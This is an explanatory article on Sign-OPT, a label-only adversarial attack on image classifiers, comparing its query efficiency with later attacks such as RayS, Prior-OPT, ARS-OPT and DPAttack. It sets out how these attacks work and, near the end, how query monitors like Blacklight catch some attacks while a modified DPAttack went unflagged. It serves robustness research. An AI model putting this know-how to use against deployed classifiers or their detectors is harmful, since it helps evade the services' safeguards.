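The Sign-OPT abstract claims 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the state of the art. This is about right for the Boundary Attack and OPT-attack. On ImageNet, Sign-OPT had a smaller distortion after 30,000 queries than either of them after 160,000, a factor of more than five. Cheng and colleagues add that the other attacks needed over 200,000 queries to get the distortion below 3.0, which makes the factor nearly seven. The targeted MNIST result gives a factor of at least ten.

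In untargeted attacks on the small datasets, Sign-OPT had reached 1.54 on MNIST and 0.26 on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 queries. OPT-attack was still at 1.76 on MNIST after 14,000 queries and 0.33 on CIFAR-10 after 12,000. Sign-OPT therefore reduced the number of queries by a factor of at least three. The true factor may be higher, because OPT-attack had not caught up by the last budget listed. No single factor describes the comparison with Guessing Smart, which starts well and then stalls.

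In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues compare Sign-OPT with HopSkipJumpAttack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They call the two comparable in the number of queries, with Sign-OPT reaching a better solution in some cases. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that Sign-OPT is "overwhelmingly better than current hard-label black-box attacks", since HopSkipJumpAttack was a current attack. They didn't compare the two on ImageNet, where label-only attacks need the most queries and a difference would matter most.

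### Why results from different papers can't fill the gap

The ImageNet results in HopSkipJumpAttack's own paper are hard to compare with Sign-OPT's. Both papers test attacks on a 50-layer ResNet, measure L2 distortion, and include the older Boundary Attack and OPT-attack, but those two attacks behave very differently in the two papers.

| Untargeted attack on ImageNet | Chen and colleagues, 5,000 queries | Chen and colleagues, 20,000 queries | Cheng and colleagues, 4,000 queries | Cheng and colleagues, 30,000 queries |
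|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 31.95 | 2.71 | 209.63 | 17.40 |
| OPT-attack | 13.91 | 5.26 | 83.85 | 16.77 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 2.30 | 0.84 | not tested | not tested |
| Sign-OPT | not tested | not tested | 23.19 | 2.99 |

Chen and colleagues got the Boundary Attack down to a median of 2.71 with 20,000 queries, while Cheng and colleagues still had it at 17.40 after 30,000. Mixing the two sets of results would make the Boundary Attack appear to beat Sign-OPT, which reached 2.99 after 30,000 queries. The older attacks also rank differently in the two papers. The Boundary Attack is well ahead of OPT-attack at 20,000 queries in Chen and colleagues' results, but slightly behind it at 30,000 in Cheng and colleagues' results.

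The starting point could explain part of this. Chen and colleagues started all the untargeted attacks from the same kind of blend with noise, while Sign-OPT normally starts from the best of 100 random directions. Brendel and colleagues described the Boundary Attack as "very stable" against the choice of starting point, but they ran it for about a million queries per image, and a bad start matters more when the limit is 20,000. *CGBA* (2023), which introduces a later label-only attack, reports that starting from the best of just a few target-class images can significantly improve a targeted attack.

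But a start from noise can't explain a distortion of 209.63 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, random noise is only about 150 away from a typical photograph, and the Boundary Attack reduces the distance as it runs. Cheng and colleagues may have used a different pixel scale or a more distant start. If the scale was different, the distortions in the two papers aren't in the same units.

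Implementations can differ too. Cheng and colleagues took the Boundary Attack from Foolbox, a software library of attacks, and Chen and colleagues used public code with its suggested settings. Chen and colleagues also clipped every altered image to the valid pixel range, which can only make the change smaller.

The choice between averages and medians also matters. If an attack reaches a distortion of 1 on 90 images and gets stuck at 50 on the other 10, its median is 1 and its average is 5.9. Chen and colleagues report medians, but the OPT-attack preprint reports averages.

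These problems are common in the field. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveyed 20 recent black-box attacks and found that new papers often don't compare their method with other leading ones. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) points out that papers also make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. In the targeted attacks here, for example, Sign-OPT chooses its starting point from 100 training images of the target class, while Chen and colleagues gave each attack a single image from the test set.

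The two papers' results are easier to compare on the small datasets, where OPT-attack performed similarly in both. On CIFAR-10, its distortion was 0.77 in both papers, after 4,000 queries in one and 5,000 in the other. At those budgets, Sign-OPT had reached 0.26 and HopSkipJumpAttack 0.21. On MNIST, OPT-attack reached 3.65 and 3.76, Sign-OPT 1.54 and HopSkipJumpAttack 1.67. The papers used different networks, so the small gaps between Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack don't show which is better, but they are consistent with the appendix's conclusion that the two are comparable. On ImageNet, OPT-attack's distortion is six times as large in one paper as in the other at similar budgets, so the results can't be compared this way. Comparing Sign-OPT with HopSkipJumpAttack on large photographs requires running both on the same images and network, which Ma and colleagues and others later did.

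## Sign-OPT as a baseline, 2020 to 2026

In a September 2019 post for the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Cheng and colleagues presented Sign-OPT as a tool for defenders as well as an attack, calling it a "practical and query-efficient robustness evaluation tool". They warned that attackers can use a more efficient attack more often and more widely, and urged researchers and security professionals to build safeguards, but didn't propose any. Later papers have mostly used Sign-OPT as a baseline that a new attack should beat.

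### What an attack's result proves

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance from the original image to the nearest error. If it finds an adversarial example with a distortion of 3, the nearest error is at most 3 away. If an attack finds nothing within 3, there may still be an error that close, because the attack may have searched badly.

A company testing its own network has the gradients and would normally start with a white-box attack. A label-only attack such as Sign-OPT is still a useful check, because some defences make the gradients misleading without moving the decision boundary much. But a weak attack can miss adversarial examples that a stronger one would find.

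### RayS and the maximum-change norm

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) keeps the boundary distance g(θ) but no longer estimates its gradient. The attack is untargeted and measures a change by its L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Changing every value by the maximum allowed amount gives the same norm as changing only one by that amount, and strong attacks tend to change them all by the maximum. RayS therefore searches only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1.

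RayS starts with every entry of the direction at +1 and tries flipping the signs of large blocks of entries, then of progressively smaller ones. After each flip, it uses what is essentially Sign-OPT's one-query test to check whether the boundary is closer along the new direction. If it is, RayS keeps the flip and measures the new distance by binary search; otherwise, it drops the flip. RayS has no step size to tune.

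Chen and Gu gave each attack 10,000 queries per image on 1,000 images from each dataset. The table shows how often each attack succeeded within the L∞ limit in the column heading.

| Untargeted attack | MNIST (0.3) | CIFAR-10 (0.031) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 (0.05) | ImageNet, Inception-v3 (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-attack | 20.9% | 31.0% | 14.2% | 21.9% |
| Sign-OPT | 62.8% | 60.1% | 36.0% | 39.9% |
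| HopSkipJumpAttack | 91.2% | 99.7% | 19.9% | 23.7% |
| RayS | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.9% |

The test favours RayS because Cheng and colleagues designed Sign-OPT for the L2 norm. Chen and Gu acknowledge this and say that their findings don't conflict with the 2020 results.

The same paper shows that a failed attack doesn't prove a network is robust. Chen and Gu attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had gone through adversarial training, a defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data. The network labelled 87.4 percent of ordinary images correctly. Under Sign-OPT, with up to 40,000 queries per image, it still got 85.1 percent right, so a tester using only Sign-OPT might have thought it almost unbreakable. RayS cut its accuracy to 54.0 percent, and projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack, cut it to 50.6 percent.

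Label-only attacks can also expose weaknesses that a white-box attack does not. Adversarial interpolation training, a newer defence, kept 75.3 percent accuracy under PGD, a white-box attack, but only 46.9 percent under RayS, a label-only one. Sign-OPT left it at 84.2 percent, so it would not have revealed the weakness.

### Prior-OPT: hints from surrogate models

For several years after RayS, attacks that search over directions got less attention than those that walk along the boundary. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues surveyed 20 attacks in 2021, including RayS and HopSkipJumpAttack but not Sign-OPT. Ma and colleagues said direction search drew little interest because it had not overtaken the boundary methods in query efficiency. In 2025 they tried to make Sign-OPT more query-efficient by giving it information from surrogate models.

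Each hint is the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance. The attacker finds the surrogate's boundary along θ by binary search, which uses no queries to the target. At the boundary, the surrogate gives equal scores to the true class and the highest-scoring other class. The attacker then computes the gradient, with respect to θ, of the true class's score minus the other class's score. This gradient points the same way as the gradient of the distance, because a change in θ that increases the score difference moves the boundary farther out.

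Ma and colleagues built two attacks on this idea. Prior-Sign-OPT includes the hint among the random vectors and tests its sign with only one query, so even a good hint gets no more weight than a random vector. Prior-OPT uses binary search to measure how fast g changes along the hint and along the combined random vectors, and weights the two accordingly. With one surrogate, this adds two measurements per gradient estimate, each taking tens of queries.

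The weighting makes a large difference. Suppose a hint for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient. With 200 vectors, the paper's formulas give an expected cosine of about 0.029 for Sign-OPT, 0.036 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 0.104 for Prior-OPT.

The random vectors are still necessary. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, a vision transformer, a version of Prior-Sign-OPT that used only the hint from one surrogate got stuck at a mean distortion of about 51, while plain Sign-OPT reached 13.2 after 20,000 queries.

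### ARS-OPT: adding momentum

ARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues published in December 2025, changes how the attack uses its gradient estimates. Sign-OPT takes each step from its current direction and keeps no record of earlier steps. ARS-OPT adds a momentum vector, m, that accumulates those steps.

1. Blend θ with m to get a lookahead direction, roughly where the search is heading.
2. Run the one-query tests around the lookahead direction and combine the signed vectors. Then measure how fast g changes along the result.
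3. Step from the lookahead direction to get the new θ, and update m with a scaled-up copy of the same gradient estimate.

PARS-OPT adds surrogate hints in the same way as Prior-OPT.

### Results on the same images

Both papers tested their attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with fixed query budgets and reported the mean L2 distortion. In targeted attacks, every method started from the same image of the target class, so Sign-OPT could not choose among 100 starting images as it usually does. The papers tested the version of Sign-OPT that uses exactly perpendicular random vectors.

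The table gives results from Xu and colleagues for a convolutional network (Inception-v4) and a vision transformer (Swin Transformer). QEBA is a 2020 version of HopSkipJumpAttack that searches a smaller space.

| Attack | Extra help | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
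| HopSkipJumpAttack | none | 44.53 | 11.65 | 10.64 | 19.52 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | none | 48.23 | 8.79 | 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 46.60 | 9.30 | 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| QEBA | smaller space | 16.54 | 3.66 | 7.02 | 9.25 | 8.91 |
| ARS-OPT-S | smaller space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |
| Prior-OPT | two surrogates | 13.42 | 3.12 | 4.90 | 17.98 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT | two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 3.23 | 12.32 | 6.90 |

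These tests provide the comparison with HopSkipJumpAttack on large photographs that was missing in 2020. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, Sign-OPT trailed HopSkipJumpAttack at 2,000 queries but had overtaken it by 4,000. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT's mean distortion was 7 to 46 percent smaller on all eight networks that Ma and colleagues tested. But because HopSkipJumpAttack led early, its distortion averaged over the whole run was lower on five of the eight networks, so the better choice depends on the query budget.

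In targeted attacks on Swin Transformer, Sign-OPT fell behind HopSkipJumpAttack. It still led at 4,000 queries, but HopSkipJumpAttack had caught up by 6,000. Between 10,000 and 20,000 queries, Sign-OPT's distortion fell only from 25.27 to 19.95, while HopSkipJumpAttack's fell from 21.73 to 12.75. Better gradient estimates didn't fix this, since Prior-OPT with two surrogates still ended at 18.33. ARS-OPT reached 6.96 without any surrogate, which suggests that the problem is how Sign-OPT takes its steps.

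Xu and colleagues attribute ARS-OPT's gains over Sign-OPT to its lookahead direction, which they say lowers the risk of getting stuck in a local minimum. But ARS-OPT also replaces Sign-OPT's line search with a preset step size, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from momentum. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT.

Sign-OPT did badly on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which the researchers used as a classifier with 1,000 classes. After 10,000 queries, the attack had brought only 19.4 percent of images below the success threshold, a distortion of 12.27. CLIP would have looked robust if Sign-OPT had been the only test, but ARS-OPT reached 30.7 percent and PARS-OPT with two surrogates reached 78.8 percent. Ma and colleagues reached 89.8 percent with Prior-OPT and five surrogates.

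Both papers report that their own surrogate-assisted attacks performed best against adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The surrogates were also adversarially trained, so these results assume an attacker who knows what kind of defence to expect and has a similar network.

The second paper isn't an independent check on the first. All four Prior-OPT researchers also worked on ARS-OPT, and the Sign-OPT figures that appear in both papers are the same.

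### Which gains are like for like

Much of the gap between Sign-OPT and the best attacks comes from their use of surrogate models or a smaller search space, which Sign-OPT didn't have. Among the attacks that Xu and colleagues list as using neither, Sign-OPT had the lowest distortion after 10,000 untargeted queries on Inception-v4, but the highest after 20,000 targeted queries on Swin Transformer.

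Searching a smaller space is a large advantage by itself. ARS-OPT-S is ARS-OPT with random vectors drawn from a space of 9,408 dimensions instead of the 268,203 of a full Inception-v4 image. The accuracy of a sign-based estimate falls with the square root of the dimension, so the smaller space makes the estimate about five times as accurate for the part of the gradient that lies in that space. On Inception-v4, this cut ARS-OPT's untargeted distortion from 9.30 to 3.92. QEBA's lead over HopSkipJumpAttack is similar. Neither paper tried Sign-OPT in a smaller space, though the method allows it.

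Surrogates help most when they resemble the target. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, Prior-OPT cut the untargeted distortion on the closely related ResNet-101 from Sign-OPT's 4.75 to 2.16. On ViT, a vision transformer, the same surrogate gave a distortion of 5.20, worse than Sign-OPT's 4.57. Replacing it with ConViT, another transformer, reduced the distortion to 3.75.

In targeted attacks on ViT, Prior-OPT did worse than Sign-OPT even with both surrogates, ending at 12.65 after 20,000 queries compared with 8.27. Ma and colleagues suggest that the binary searches aren't worth the queries they use when the hints are poor. Prior-Sign-OPT, which skips those searches, reached 7.54. Under the L∞ norm, Sign-OPT also beat every surrogate-assisted version on ViT after 10,000 queries, though the closest was only slightly worse.

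A better starting direction helps mainly early in the attack. Ma and colleagues tried starting Prior-OPT from an adversarial example made on the surrogate. On Inception-v4, this cut the distortion after 1,000 queries from 49.28 to 22.85. By 10,000 queries, the version with the ordinary start had the lower distortion, at 4.03 compared with 4.55.

### Budgets below 100 queries

The start matters far more when the query budget is tiny. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DPAttack, which is meant to work with fewer than 100 queries. Sign-OPT can't compete at that scale, because it uses at least 300 queries before its first step. DPAttack belongs to the RayS family, and its developers compare it mainly with RayS and later attacks.

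DPAttack builds its first direction from the image, without any queries. It measures how strongly the image varies at coarse and fine scales and creates noise with the same balance. On ResNet-50, the average L∞ distance to the boundary was 0.078 along this direction, compared with 0.363 along ordinary random noise and 0.518 along RayS's starting direction. DPAttack then flips signs in groups that follow the pattern of the noise.

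With 50 queries per image and an L∞ limit of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 55 percent of 200 ImageNet images, compared with 16.5 percent for RayS and 6 percent for HopSkipJumpAttack. Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of the starting point. With 500 queries on a vision transformer, DPAttack's search succeeded 85.5 percent of the time from its own starting point and 70.5 percent of the time from random noise.

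The advantage was smaller on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. With 1,000 queries, the better version of DPAttack succeeded on 50.5 percent of images and RayS on 44.5 percent.

### Is the number of queries the right cost?

Nearly all these comparisons measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it uses. This makes sense when a service charges for each query. Liu and colleagues tested only one rival attack on four commercial services because the queries were expensive.

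But the query count doesn't include the work of obtaining a suitable surrogate network and running it throughout the attack. With 10,000 queries per image on ResNet-101, Sign-OPT took 112 seconds and Prior-OPT took 342 seconds on the same graphics processor. Ma and colleagues argue that queries are the main constraint in practice, which is probably right for a paid service.

Average query counts can also mislead when they include only successful attacks. In Chen and Gu's MNIST test, OPT-attack averaged fewer queries than Sign-OPT (3,261 against 3,784), but it succeeded on only a third as many images, presumably the easiest ones. Comparing distortions at a fixed number of queries, as the two 2025 papers do, avoids this problem.

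The query count matters less if a service watches for suspicious queries. Liu and colleagues ran several attacks against Blacklight, which detects closely related queries. It caught HopSkipJumpAttack and RayS in every run, after an average of 9 and 5 queries respectively. They didn't report a result for Sign-OPT, which also sends long runs of near-identical images. If a service blocks an account after a dozen queries, it makes little difference whether an attack needs 10,000 or 50,000. The number of accounts the attacker would lose is a better measure of how hard the attack is.

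Detection rates, like failed attacks, are evidence only about the attacks tested. Blacklight, for example, never flagged a modified version of DPAttack.

Some queries may also be riskier than others. A service that filters banned images might suspend a user for sending one it recognises, but it wouldn't react to one it misses. About half of Sign-OPT's test images should fall on each side of the decision boundary, so the service would recognise about half of them. Two attacks that use the same number of queries could carry quite different risks, and none of these comparisons reports the two kinds of query separately.
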